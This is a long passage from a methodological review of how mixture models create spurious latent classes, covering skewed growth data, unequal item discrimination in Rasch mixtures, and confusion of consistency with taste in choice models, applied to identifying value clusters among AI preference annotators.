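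Guerra-Peña and Steinley (2016) had already found that BIC chooses too many classes in large non-normal samples. The sample size at which this happens probably depends on how the model treats variances. In the 2020 simulation, adding a second class to a model of normal data raised BIC by about the penalty for three parameters. A second class would add three parameters (an average level, an average rate and a class share) if both classes had the same variances. If classes can have different variances, a false class can fit a long tail more closely. False classes may therefore become likely at smaller sample sizes under some variance settings than others, and many researchers leave these settings at the software's default.

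Guerra-Peña and Steinley also found that skew in a covariate, a background variable used to predict growth, can make it harder to select the right number of classes even if the scores are normally distributed. Heavy tails can cause errors even without skew. When skewness was 0 and kurtosis was 4, the bootstrap test's error rate rose with sample size.

### Classes that can be skewed

If the normal assumption causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to let each class have a non-normal shape. Guerra-Peña and colleagues refitted the same samples with three alternatives: skew-normal classes, which can be lopsided; $t$ classes, which can have heavy tails; and skew-$t$ classes, which can be lopsided and have heavy tails. Wei and colleagues developed growth mixtures with an even more flexible family, the generalized hyperbolic distributions.

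With skew-$t$ classes, BIC almost never chose two classes in any condition. With 3,200 people and mild skew, BIC wrongly chose two classes in 86% of samples when the classes were normal. Allowing only asymmetry (skew-normal classes) reduced this to 27%, while allowing only heavy tails ($t$ classes) raised it to 99%.

The average BIC values are more informative than the error rates. For 3,200 people with mild skew, they were as follows:

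| Within-class distribution | One class | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 65,064 | 65,042 |
| Skew-$t$ | 64,342 | 64,408 |

Adding a second normal class, which the population did not contain, improved BIC by 22, while keeping one class and changing its shape improved it by 722 with about the same number of extra parameters.

Comparing classes of several shapes doesn't always show whether there is only one population. In these samples, the model with two $t$ classes had the best average BIC, 26 points better than the single skew-$t$ class. This is weak evidence of a general failure, because the $t$ model produced a usable solution in only 37% of the samples, so the averages cover different sets of samples. But it would not be surprising if BIC sometimes favored the wrong combination of class shape and number, because the simulation made its skewed scores by transforming normal ones,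 and none of the models, including the skew-$t$, had exactly the right form.

Guerra-Peña and colleagues conclude that the skew-$t$ model kept false positives below 5% across all conditions, but in their results the adjusted Lo–Mendell–Rubin test gave false positives in 6% to 11% of samples of 200. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that every simulated population had one group, so a method that always chose one class would have got a perfect score. The simulation did not measure how well the skew-$t$ model finds groups that do exist, which readers need to know to interpret its low error rate.

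Missed groups are a real concern because one skewed class may fit the lopsided distribution formed by a large group of typical people and a small group with high scores. *Implementing continuous non-normal skewed distributions in latent growth mixture modeling* (2019) examined both false and missed groups and found that accuracy depended on the kind of misspecification and on how far apart the classes were. Some of the skewed models also had computational problems. Allowing skew within classes reduces false groups at the risk of missing real ones, and the balance depends on how distinct the real groups are.

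In real data, the number of classes selected can depend on the distribution assumed within each class. Guerra-Peña and colleagues analysed four reading scores from each of 3,856 American children, collected in kindergarten and first grade. The first scores were strongly skewed (skewness 1.97) and the last were almost symmetric (−0.15). BIC selected four classes with skew-$t$ distributions, five with normal distributions, and six with either skew-normal or $t$ distributions. The researchers treat the lower skew-$t$ count as support for their simulation. But nobody knows how many groups of readers there were, if any, and the model with the lowest BIC overall had six skew-normal classes.

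Changing the scale can have a similar effect. *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* fitted growth mixtures to body mass index, which is skewed, and then to its logarithm. The largest class had a very similar trajectory both times, with 88% of people on the original scale and 75% on the logarithmic one. The smaller classes changed, and on the logarithmic scale the model separated people with moderate starting values in a new way. Annotators' ratings are especially exposed to this problem because the numbers on a slider have no natural unit. If a minority class disappears after a reasonable change of scale, it may have been a product of the original scale.

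### Wrong curves, covariates and covariances

Some misspecifications do less harm than skew. In *The Effect of Model Misspecification on Growth Mixture Model Class Enumeration*, McNeish and Harring (2017) simulated two others. In one, the model treated nonlinear covariate effects as linear. In the other, it used the wrong covariance matrix for starting levels and rates of change, so it misdescribed how much these vary between people and how they are related. BIC and the bootstrap test still did extremely well at telling one population from several if the analyst ran the fitting algorithm from many random starting points. With the software's default settings, they did far worse. Some apparent failures of a criterion may therefore occur because the algorithm did not find the best-fitting version of the model.

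A growth model can also assume the wrong shape of curve. If everyone's growth slows with age, a model that allows only straight lines may use several classes to approximate one bend. Liu (2011), in *Using Latent Profile Models and Unstructured Growth Mixture Models*, recommends a mixture that assumes no particular shape of growth as a promising first step for counting classes when the shape may be wrong. The analyst can fit specific curves afterwards.

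Errors in covariance become much more serious when the model leaves out lasting individual differences. A latent class growth model does this by setting the variance of starting levels and growth rates within a class to zero. Everyone in a class then has the same underlying curve, and their scores differ from it only by independent errors. This is the growth model most like a Bradley–Terry mixture, which also allows no lasting differences within a class.

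A latent class growth model would tend to favour a second class in Bauer and Curran's population even if all the scores were perfectly normal. A person's scores on any two occasions correlate at between 0.32 and 0.50, but the model with one class predicts a correlation of zero. If the population is split in half by people's average standing across the five occasions, the lower half's curve rises from about 0.2 to 2.3 and the upper half's from about 1.8 to 6.1. Using these two curves instead of one improves the fit by at least 0.39 nats per person. The second class adds three parameters, so BIC would typically favour it with only a few dozen people.

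The data contain no groups and no skew, but the result would look like a clear finding that one half of the population progresses twice as fast as the other. A growth mixture model that allowed normal variation within a class would need only one class. The gain is more than fifty times the 0.007 nats that mild skew contributed in the simulations. For models of annotators, ignoring lasting differences within a class may therefore produce more false groups than getting the shape of those differences slightly wrong.

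Models that allow for these differences often fail to converge because they have many variances to estimate. Researchers commonly respond by forcing every class to have the same variances and covariances. *Nonconvergence, Covariance Constraints, and Class Enumeration in Growth Mixture Models* (2022) found that this performs quite poorly. In its simulations, covariance pattern models converged most often and were the most likely to find the correct number of classes. These models directly describe how much scores vary on each occasion within a class and how strongly they correlate between occasions, without estimating a separate curve for each person.

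## Do false groups appear in yes-or-no test answers?

Growth models describe measurements on a continuous scale, but annotators often give yes-or-no labels. Exams produce data of the same form, with "correct" in place of "harmful". Many people answer many questions, a marker scores each answer 1 or 0, and an analyst uses the pattern to infer something hidden about each person. Psychometricians have fitted mixture models to exam answers since 1990, and these models do sometimes produce several groups where there is only one. The best-documented cause is that some questions separate people more sharply than others.

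### Models of a test answer

The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each person $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $d_j$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \sigma(\theta_i - d_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. With labels, $\theta_i$ is the annotator's strictness and $d_j$ is how mild the text is.

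The Rasch model assumes that all questions discriminate equally. If one person's ability is higher than another's by 1, their log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are higher by 1 on every question. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each question its own discrimination $\alpha_j$:

$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(\alpha_j(\theta_i - d_j)\big).$$

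A three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of success, for people who guess.

A mixture Rasch model has $K$ latent classes, each with its own set of difficulties $d_{jk}$ and its own distribution of ability $f_k$. The likelihood of person $i$'s whole answer sheet is

$$L_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \int \prod_j \sigma(\theta - d_{jk})^{x_{ij}}\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta - d_{jk})\big)^{1-x_{ij}} f_k(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

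Members of a class can differ permanently in ability, which a Bradley–Terry mixture doesn't allow. But if one question is harder than another for one member of a class, it must be harder by the same amount for every other member.

Sen and Cohen (2022), in *The Impact of Sample Size and Various Other Factors*, note that researchers have used this model more often than mixture models with more parameters because it is simpler. They add that its assumption of equal discrimination may lead to false classes.

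### A mathematics test with too many classes

Alexeev, Templin and Cohen (2011), in *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, fitted the mixture Rasch model to a statewide test. The test had been calibrated to the three-parameter model, so the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination was probably false. They could offer an explanation for the classes they found, but they suspected that the classes came from using the wrong model. To check, they simulated a single population from the two-parameter model, and the mixture Rasch model needed more than one class to fit the data.

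Kuang's course notes on the paper, *xiaoxue‘s review*, give more detail on the design. The simulations used tests of 10 or 30 questions and between 600 and 3,000 people. Extra classes appeared even when discrimination varied only moderately, with a variance of 0.09 on the logarithmic scale. At that variance, about two thirds of the questions have a discrimination between 0.74 and 1.35, a range that few test designers would find alarming.

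Another simulation varied how many of 30 questions broke the Rasch assumption, from one to ten. The weaker the discrimination of these questions, the more of them it took to produce a second class. Sen (2014), in *Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality*, reports that a single highly discriminating question was enough. The samples were large, at 4,000 to 8,000 people.

Alexeev and colleagues also simulated populations with two real classes. BIC chose two classes in every sample, whether the mixture used Rasch or two-parameter classes, so the more flexible model still detected the real groups. But these groups differed greatly. In the 15-question version, the five easiest questions for one class were the five hardest for the other. Groups of annotators with different values might disagree much less.

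### How unequal discrimination creates a false class

Suppose annotators decide whether texts invade privacy. They all have the same idea of privacy and differ only in how much they care about it. Text A reveals where a private citizen works, and text B describes a celebrity's holiday. Half the annotators label each text an invasion, so both have a difficulty of 0. Answers depend strongly on concern for privacy for A ($\alpha = 2$) but only weakly for B ($\alpha = 0.5$), perhaps because answers to B also depend on how much people know about the celebrity.

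| Annotator | Labels text A | Labels text B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ($\theta = 1$) | 88% | 62% |
| Lenient ($\theta = -1$) | 12% | 38% |

A Rasch model with one class has to give the two texts the same difficulty, because annotators label them equally often overall. It therefore predicts that every annotator is as likely to label A as B. But in the table, strict annotators label A more often than B, and lenient annotators do the reverse.

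According to *Psychometric Modeling to Identify Examinees' Strategy Differences during Testing*, model-fitting software handles errors like these by putting people whose answers don't match the difficulties of their class into a new class and estimating separate difficulties for them. In this example, A would look like the worse invasion of privacy in a class of mostly strict annotators, while B would look worse in a class of mostly lenient ones.

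There is only one scale of concern here, and some texts measure it better than others. A researcher could easily misinterpret this pattern as a disagreement about values, with one community protecting private citizens and the other protecting public figures. Thirty texts of varying sharpness would make the pattern clearer, because each annotator's answers would include many comparisons between sharp and blunt texts.

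Comparisons between AI responses can have the same problem. If annotators differ by degree in how much they like detail, a pair of responses with very different lengths will separate them sharply, while a pair with similar lengths will hardly separate them.

### How often BIC chose the false class

Lee (2012), in *The Impact of Missing Data on the Dichotomous Mixture IRT Models*, measured the error rate using simulated tests in which everyone belonged to one class. The easy questions had a discrimination of 2 and the hard ones 1. Lee fitted mixture Rasch models with one, two and three classes.

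With 10 questions and 600 people, BIC chose more than one class in about 65% of samples. This rose to 96% with 30 questions and 600 people, and to over 99% with 10 questions and 1,200 people. When all questions discriminated equally, the error rate was never above 3%. BIC was also almost always right when Lee fitted two-parameter classes to the data with unequal discrimination.

These rates let us estimate the size of the effect. With 10 questions, a second class adds 11 parameters, so at 600 people BIC favors it only if the log-likelihood rises by more than about 35 nats. BIC chose the extra class somewhat more than half the time, so the typical gain must have been slightly above 35 nats, or about 0.06 nats per person. At 1,200 people the gain would be at least 70 nats and the penalty only 39, which is consistent with BIC almost always choosing the false class at that sample size. Mild skew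 in the growth models contributed about 0.007 nats per person, so a twofold difference in discrimination is a considerably stronger source of false classes.

Lee also simulated populations with two real classes and unequal discrimination. With 30 questions, BIC almost always selected the correct two classes with 600 people, but almost always selected three when the sample doubled to 1,200.

The same conflict between models appeared in real data from 351 students who took a 73-question mathematics pretest. Adding a second Rasch class improved BIC by 35 points. Keeping one class and letting discrimination vary improved it by 135 points, with almost the same number of extra parameters. Adding a second class to the two-parameter model then made BIC much worse, although Akaike's criterion was still better with two classes. Lee plotted the question difficulties for the two Rasch classes and found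 that they crossed, meaning that some questions were relatively easier for one class and some for the other. Lee describes this pattern as characteristic of latent classes, but the example of the two texts shows that unequal discrimination produces it too.

More flexible classes need more data. Sen and Cohen simulated 158,400 datasets and found that mixtures of this kind needed more than 2,000 people for stable estimates, and complex models needed even more. They cite a review of 101 applications with a median sample of 1,000.

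### Unusual distributions of ability

Mixture models of test answers usually assume that ability is normally distributed within a class. Sen tested this assumption by simulating single-class data with five distributions of ability and fitting one- and two-class models to each sample. The simulated questions had the same properties as those in a mathematics test from Florida. Sen used three answer models and fitted each sample with the same type of model that generated it, so unequal discrimination among questions could not produce a false second class. The table shows how often BIC wrongly chose two classes in samples of 2,000 people. The first figure in each cell is for 10 questions and the second is for 28.

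| Distribution of ability | Standard deviation | Mixture Rasch | Mixture two-parameter | Mixture three-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 22%, 0% | 20%, 0% | 28%, 0% |
| Flattened | 1.00 | 20%, 0% | 8%, 0% | 34%, 0% |
| Skewed | 1.00 | 56%, 0% | 88%, 52% | 8%, 0% |
| Uniform | 1.15 | 100%, 100% | 36%, 0% | 12%, 0% |
| Two peaks | 1.80 | 100%, 100% | 2%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Sen concludes that uniform and two-peaked distributions produce false classes in the mixture Rasch model, and that the richer models are more robust. The false classes may be due more to the spread of ability than to the shape of its distribution. Sen fixed the standard deviation within each class at 1, which was too small for these two distributions but correct for the other three. A two-parameter model can compensate by raising all its discriminations, but a Rasch model can't. Sen's discrimination estimates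 were least accurate for the two-peaked distribution and next least accurate for the uniform one, which supports this explanation. Letting the model estimate the spread might produce far fewer false classes.

It is also debatable whether the classes in the last row are false. Sen produced the two peaks by combining people from two normal distributions, centred on −1.5 and 1.5. Sen counts these people as one class because each question has the same difficulty for all of them. Among annotators, the equivalent would be a lenient group and a strict group that agree about which texts are worse. Such groups would be real, though not necessarily value clusters.

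The richer models did not always make fewer errors. With skewed ability and 28 questions, the two-parameter mixture was wrong in 52% of samples and the Rasch mixture in none. The error rates for short tests should also be treated with some caution, because they are high even when ability is normally distributed. Sen calculated BIC from an average over the posterior distribution instead of the maximised likelihood, and Lee's conventional BIC made almost no errors in the comparable Rasch case.

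An analyst can check for non-normal ability before fitting a mixture. *The generalized Hausman test for detecting non‐normality in the latent variable distribution* (Guastadisegni, Cagnone and colleagues, 2024) estimates the two-parameter model twice, once assuming normal ability and once allowing a more flexible distribution. A large difference between the two sets of estimates indicates that ability isn't normal. In the paper's simulations, this test did better than the alternatives under most conditions. However, it can't distinguish a skewed population from one with a small strict group, because both would be non-normal.

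### Missing answers

Annotators skip questions, and most never see most prompts. Lee mainly wanted to find out whether missing answers alone can create classes. Lee deleted answers to some questions in complete simulated tests, using two methods. In the first, people with low scores on the other questions were more likely to have answers deleted. In the second, a wrong answer was three times as likely to be deleted as a right one.

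The effect of missing answers depended on the criterion. With 30 equally discriminating questions and 1,200 people, Akaike's criterion correctly chose one class in 63% of complete samples. At the higher rate of missing answers, this fell to 40% with the first kind of deletion and 20% with the second. BIC was right in at least 97% of samples in all three cases, which suggests that missing answers have almost no effect for an analyst who uses it. Lee concludes that missing answers can produce false classes, but much less readily than unequal discrimination does.

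This is reassuring only for data like Lee's. Lee deleted answers by the same rule for everyone, so the deletion could distort the difficulty of a question without making people look different. In the worst case, with 10 questions, the typical error in the estimated difficulties rose from 0.10 to 0.60, while BIC still chose one class in every sample. Lee didn't simulate the case where some annotators skip sensitive prompts and others answer all of them. The distortion would then differ between people, and a mixture model could represent it as a class.

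### Removing ability from the model

If the distribution of ability causes trouble, one solution is to make the classes independent of it. This is possible in a Rasch model because a person's total score contains all the information that their answers provide about ability. Once the total is known, which particular questions the person got right depends only on the difficulties. For a person with total score $r_i$, the probability of their answers is

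$$h(x_i \mid r_i, d) = \frac{\exp\big(-\sum_j x_{ij} d_j\big)}{\gamma_{r_i}(d)},$$

where $\gamma_{r_i}(d)$ adds up the same exponential over every possible answer sheet with that total. The ability $\theta_i$ has disappeared. If an annotator labels exactly one of two texts, the probability that it is text A is $\sigma(d_B - d_A)$, however strict the annotator is. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $-d$ as the reward.

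Conditional maximum likelihood estimates the difficulties from $h$ alone, so with one class the distribution of ability doesn't matter. Frick, Strobl and Zeileis (2014), in *Rasch Mixture Models for DIF Detection*, explain why this advantage disappears in a mixture. The probability that person $i$ belongs to class $k$ is

$$p_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\, h(x_i \mid r_i, d_k)\, g_k(r_i)}{\sum_{l} \pi_l\, h(x_i \mid r_i, d_l)\, g_l(r_i)},$$

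where $g_k(r)$ is the share of class $k$ with total score $r$. Suppose 30% of one class and 10% of another have the same total as a certain annotator. This favours the first class by three to one, whichever texts the annotator labelled. Classes can therefore form around differences in strictness, and a wrong assumption about the distribution of scores can affect the estimated difficulties.

Frick and colleagues solve this by giving every class the same distribution of scores. The term $g$ then cancels, and only differences in relative difficulty can separate the classes. They wanted to detect failures of measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way for everyone. In their example, students come from two types of school, one with higher average ability, and take one of two courses that emphasise different topics. The method should group the students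 by course rather than by school. Applied to annotators, it should group them by which texts they consider worse rather than by how strict they are, and such groups are much closer to what researchers mean by a value cluster.

The method doesn't solve the problem that Alexeev and colleagues found. As Sen notes, conditional likelihood works only for the Rasch family, because the total score contains all the information about ability only when questions discriminate equally. In the privacy example, among annotators who label exactly one of the two texts, a strict annotator picks A 82% of the time and a lenient one 18%. Strictness still affects the answers after the total is fixed, so an extra class can still improve the fit.

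Annotators who label everything or nothing also drop out, since each of those totals can come from only one answer sheet. In the earlier example of five borderline texts and evenly spread strictness, they would make up a third of all annotators.

The restriction can also make real groups harder to find. If all the students at the stronger schools took the same course, the groups would differ in both total score and relative difficulty, and the assumption of equal score distributions would be wrong. Similarly, a community of annotators with distinct views on harm may well be stricter overall. The method would then discard this difference, which could have helped identify the community.

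## Can differences in consistency look like differences in values?

Asking annotators to compare responses instead of labelling them removes much of the effect of strictness, because even a strict annotator has to pick one. But annotators also differ in consistency, or how closely their choices follow their own preferences. Economists call this scale, and they disagree about whether choice data can separate it from taste. A mixture model that gives every member of a class the same consistency may split annotators with the same preferences into several classes.

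### One factor multiplies every weight

Economists usually describe an option by its attributes. Let $x_j$ hold the attributes of response $j$, such as accuracy and brevity, and let $w_i$ hold the weights that annotator $i$ gives them. In the notation used here, Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, write the annotator's utility as

$$U_{ij} = w_i^{\top}x_j + \frac{1}{\beta_i}\,\varepsilon_{ij},$$

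where $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise of a standard size and $\beta_i$ is the annotator's consistency. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying everything by $\beta_i$ changes no choices:

$$\beta_i U_{ij} = (\beta_i w_i)^{\top}x_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Consistency therefore multiplies every weight, just as it multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator with half the usual noise has the same choice probabilities as one with the usual noise who cares twice as much about everything.

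Suppose two annotators agree that one response's reward is 1 higher than another's. The first has a consistency of 0.5 and picks the better response 62% of the time. The second has a consistency of 3 and picks it 95% of the time. If half of all annotators are like the first and half are like the second, and everyone answers the same 20 comparisons, each with a reward difference of 1, a single Bradley–Terry class predicts that everyone will pick the better response about 16 times. But the less consistent annotators average about 12, and the more consistent ones average about 19.

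A second class improves the fit by at least 1.1 nats per annotator. It adds 21 parameters, one for each comparison and one for the class's share of annotators, so BIC would typically favour the two-class model with about 40 annotators. The fitted mixture would put people who picked the better response at least 17 times in one class and everyone else in the other, even though all of them rank every pair of responses the same way.

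Annotators can seem inconsistent without being careless. Hess and Train define scale by how much a person's choices depend on factors that the model leaves out. An annotator who judges mainly by tone will look inconsistent in a model that includes only accuracy and brevity, even if they apply their standard perfectly. A class of apparently random choosers may therefore contain people with unusual values. Asking the same questions again would help identify them, because someone who judges by tone would repeat their answers.

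### Proportional classes and a class near zero

If annotators differ only in consistency, the weights in one class are a multiple of the weights in another. In the example, the estimated reward difference for every comparison is 0.5 in one class and 3 in the other. If the least consistent annotators choose almost at random, all the weights in their class are close to zero.

The pattern is less clear when people also have different values. Inconsistent people from every group have weights near zero, which makes them hard to tell apart, so a mixture model may put them all in one class. *An improved latent class (LC) paradigm to obtain meaningful segments* (Magidson, 2018) analyses a survey about health-care reform in which this may have happened. Respondents saw 15 lists of principles, such as equity and value for money, and marked the most and least important on each list. In a model with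 four classes, the weights had a standard deviation of only 0.35 in the largest class, which contained 39% of respondents, compared with 1.09 to 1.37 in the other three. The weights in the largest class were not a multiple of those in any other class. They correlated at 0.61 with one class, 0.45 with another and 0.06 with the third, as one might expect if the largest class contained inconsistent people from more than one group.

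Magidson interprets this class as uncertain people, because setting all its weights to zero improved BIC from 21,099.5 to 21,091.0. But the restriction lowered the log-likelihood by 33 while saving 14 parameters, so a standard likelihood-ratio test would firmly reject it. At least some of these people probably had weak preferences rather than choosing at random.

### Separate classes for preferences and consistency

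The standard latent class choice model, which Magidson, Eagle and Vermunt (2003), in *New developments in latent class choice models*, describe, gives each class its own weights and has no separate term for consistency. In 2007, Magidson and Vermunt proposed the scale-adjusted latent class model, which puts each person in two classes at once. The preference class $k$ determines the relative weights $w_k$, and the scale class $s$ determines a factor that multiplies all of them. The person's weights are then

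$$w_{ks} = e^{\lambda_s} w_k, \qquad \lambda_1 = 0.$$

Another scale class adds only two parameters, a factor and a share. In the health-care survey, another preference class adds 15.

Magidson started with three preference classes and a BIC of 21,404.8. Allowing three scale classes improved the BIC to 20,974.2 with four extra parameters, while adding a fourth preference class instead improved it only to 21,099.5. The weights in the middle scale class were about 53% as large as those in the most certain class. In the least certain class, which held 31.4% of respondents, they were about 14% as large.

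The number of preference classes remained unclear after the adjustment. With or without scale classes, BIC kept improving up to six preference classes, the most that Magidson reports. Magidson chose three by comparing each added class's gain in log-likelihood with the gain from the second class. The third class gained 46% as much as the second, the fourth 35%, and the fifth and sixth 22% each, which could support either three or four classes. Magidson judged the fourth redundant, and also preferred three because earlier health research had described three groups: people who value equity, efficiency or investment in future health. Differences in consistency therefore explain some of the extra classes in this survey, but probably not all of them.

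Some researchers use records of how people answered to help identify scale classes. In *Does Controlling for Scale Heterogeneity Better Explain Respondents’ Preference Segmentation*, Karim, Craig and Poteet (2021) surveyed single American employees choosing health insurance and used signs of random answering, such as completion time and time of day. They warn that standard latent class models often produce implausible classes because the models don't separate consistency from taste. After adjusting for consistency, they still found four taste classes. Two were very sensitive to the premium and mostly low-income, and the better-educated of the two also wanted good coverage. Members of the third cared most about quality and tended to be better off but in worse health. The fourth, which they call "stayers", responded to neither premium nor quality.

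The first three classes make sense as groups with different needs. The stayers are harder to interpret, because inconsistent answering also produces weights near zero. They may be indifferent to premium and quality, or the adjustment may have missed some inattentive people.

A Dutch study of how people value different states of health, *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, had a similar result. It put 59% of respondents in a scale class with more random answers, and it also put 29% in a taste class it labels "garbage". Age and gender predicted who was in the garbage class but not who was in the more random class, so the two classes probably reflect different things.

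### Why a scale class doesn't prove a difference in consistency

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that choices alone usually can't separate consistency from taste. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of the two, $\beta_i w_i$, so we can learn from choices how this product varies between people but not which factor is responsible.

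They illustrate this with 2,197 people in Denmark who chose between routes that differed in travel time and cost. They first assumed that the weights on time and cost were normally distributed and could be correlated. Adding a random consistency factor raised the log-likelihood by 307 for one extra parameter. The factor also changed the shape of the distribution of weights, and a better-fitting shape could have produced the same gain. Many analysts would still have taken the gain as strong evidence that people differed in consistency.

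To remove this advantage, Hess and Rose gave both the weights and the consistency factor lognormal distributions. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the factor no longer changes the shape. They then compared two models with five parameters each:

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Consistency varies, weights on time and cost are independent | −9,326.45 |
| No consistency factor, weights on time and cost are correlated | −9,326.70 |

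These are the same model written in two ways, and the tiny difference comes from simulation error. An analyst who fitted only the first version would report large differences in consistency, while one who fitted only the second would report that people who care more about time also tend to care more about cost.

Weights can rise and fall together for many reasons. In an example from Hess and Train, buyers of efficient appliances who respond strongly to rebates also respond strongly to attractive loans. Similarly, annotators who use AI at work might care more than others about both accuracy and clarity. In a model that lets weights correlate only through a consistency factor, these annotators would appear more consistent.

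Hess and Train apply the same argument to scale-adjusted classes. Three preference classes combined with three scale classes make nine classes with restricted weights, so it isn't surprising that they fit better than three ordinary classes. In the health-care survey, the improvement in BIC is good evidence that weights within a preference class vary roughly in proportion, but it doesn't show whether people with small weights were confused, hurried, less interested in the whole subject, or concerned with something the survey left out.

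This objection weakens a study of consistency more than a search for value clusters. If two classes have proportional weights, their members rank all responses the same way, whatever made the weights proportional. The cause still matters to a developer deciding how much influence each annotator should have, since it seems worse to reduce the influence of someone with unmodelled values than of someone who clicks at random.

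### When people with different preferences look merely inconsistent

A test for proportional weights can also hide real differences. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, used a survey of 318 people about marine conservation and separated out 68 whose answers looked random. A test rejected the hypothesis that the two groups had the same weights. When the model let the groups differ in consistency, the test no longer rejected shared preferences ($p = 0.08$), because the model could fit the random-looking answers by multiplying the other group's weights by 0.00000002. Any set of weights predicts random answers when scaled that close to zero.

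Few analysts would be fooled by such an extreme factor, so Davis and colleagues also simulated a subtler case with 5,000 choices from each of two groups. One group cared about four attributes, and the other was noisier and cared about only two of them. The test again rejected equal weights but accepted proportional ones, with a $p$-value of 0.9995. The noisy group's choices contained too little information to show that two of its weights were zero. An analyst will need much more data from inconsistent annotators to find out whether their values differ.

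Davis and colleagues also warn that software usually reports weights for only one scale class. In their survey of 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations, the most consistent quarter had several clear preferences about why people might not monitor fishing areas. For the other three quarters, the only clear result was that they rejected one of the seven reasons. Both results come from the same model, but someone who saw only those for the most consistent quarter might think everyone had clear preferences.

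### Measuring engagement separately

More informative data can separate some differences in consistency from differences in taste. Hess and Rose suggest measuring causes of inconsistency, measuring additional outcomes that depend on it, or using a utility function that isn't linear in the weights. Hess and Stathopoulos used the second approach in *Linking response quality to survey engagement* (2013), with a survey of 368 British rail and bus commuters. Their model gives each person an unobserved level of engagement, which affects how consistently they choose, how long they take, and how well they say they understood the survey. Engagement appears in the equations for response time and reported understanding without being multiplied by any taste weights, so these extra measurements help to identify it.

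Hess and Stathopoulos found a strong link between the two parts of their model. They treat response time as a result of engagement, because treating it as a cause of consistency can introduce bias if something else affects both. For example, experts might answer faster and also care more about accuracy. Annotation platforms could easily record response times, but Hess and Stathopoulos acknowledge that any differences in consistency unrelated to such measures still could not be separated from differences in taste.

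### Consistency alone can't reverse a preference

Multiplying a reward difference by a positive number never changes its sign. If $r(A) > r(B)$, then

$$\sigma\big(\beta_i[r(A)-r(B)]\big) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } \beta_i > 0.$$

Less consistent annotators pick their preferred option at a rate closer to 50%, but they still pick it more often than not. A class that picks $A$ 95% of the time and a class that picks it 62% of the time may have the same reward function. If the second class picked $A$ 38% of the time, a difference in consistency couldn't explain the disagreement. An estimate slightly below 50% might be due to chance, so a claim of reversed preferences needs a statistical test.

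Magidson's estimates show differences in both consistency and values. Among the most certain respondents, one preference class would choose value for money over equity 99% of the time, while another would choose equity 97% of the time. Among the least certain respondents in the same two classes, the figures fall to 65% and 62%. Lower consistency makes the disagreement much weaker, but the two classes still favour different principles.

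This rule applies to individuals and to groups whose members share a reward function, but not to the total vote in a mixed group. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer $A$ by 1 with a consistency of 0.5, and 40% prefer $B$ by 1 with a consistency of 3. Only 39% of choices will be for $A$, even though most annotators prefer it. Two populations with the same mix of values could therefore favour different responses overall if the less consistent annotators held different values in each. The rule also fails for an annotator who misunderstands the instructions and marks the worse response, since this amounts to a negative consistency.

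Two classes can have different values even if the data show no reversals. If one class gives accuracy twice the weight of brevity and the other does the opposite, both prefer a response that is more accurate and shorter. They can disagree only when one response is more accurate and the other is shorter, so a dataset with few such trade-offs may contain no reversals.

### Ignoring an attribute or caring only a little

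A similar problem arises when one weight, rather than all of them, is close to zero. Economists have often used latent classes to estimate how many people ignore an attribute such as price. In these models, each attribute's weight is either zero or a single value shared by everyone who considers it. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) cites a study in which the method implied that 90% of people ignored cost.

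A model that allows only two weights for price, zero and a larger value, may give a weight of zero to someone who cares a little about price, because zero is the closer of the two. Hess and colleagues tested this on rail and bus commuters. When they fixed the lower weight at zero, as is usual, the model implied that 44% ignored the fare and 79% ignored crowding. When they estimated the lower weight instead, the log-likelihood rose by 106 for six extra parameters, and the lower weights were clearly different from zero for every attribute except a text-message service about delays.

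Next, they allowed the weights of people who paid attention to vary continuously. The estimated shares who ignored the fare, crowding, travel time and the frequency of delays all fell to zero, but the shares were still 48% for the average length of delays and 60% for the text messages. In a second survey, of 996 rail commuters, the share who apparently ignored the fare fell only from 39% to 16%, and 80% still appeared to ignore free wifi. Many commuters plausibly don't care about wifi, so the problem is mainly that the simpler model exaggerates how many people ignore important attributes.

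The same exaggeration could affect studies of annotators. If concern for safety varies widely but nobody lacks it, a two-class model with one safety weight fixed at zero could produce a large group that appears not to care about safety. Estimating that weight instead would be an easy check. The opposite error is also possible, because a few people who ignore safety could be grouped into a larger class with low concern.

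### Estimating attention in reward modelling

Recent work on reward models has begun to include attention directly. In *Users as Annotators*, the probability that user $i$ prefers response $A$ is

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_i\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability for a fully attentive user and $\eta_i$, between 0 and 1, is the user's attentiveness. A user with $\eta_i = 0$ chooses at random. Like $\beta_i$, attentiveness can't reverse a preference, but it has a different effect on easy comparisons. A user with $\eta_i = 0.5$ never picks even an obviously better response more than 75% of the time, whereas a user with low $\beta_i$ almost always picks it if the reward difference is large enough. Occasional lapses of attention therefore don't produce exactly proportional weights. A scale-adjusted model fitted to such data would still be misspecified and might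 need extra classes.

The paper acknowledges an identification problem much like the one Hess and Rose describe. A user who picks the stronger of two AI models 60% of the time might be fully attentive with a true preference of 60%, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 and a true preference of 100%. To separate these cases, the main analysis assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often and that the developer knows this rate.

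The assumption makes users with different values look inattentive. Suppose the known rate is 74%. A careful reader who picks the stronger model only 60% of the time, perhaps because they like the other model's style, would get an estimated attentiveness of about 0.42, and one who picks the weaker model 60% of the time would get an estimate near zero. A filter that removes the least attentive users would remove these people first.

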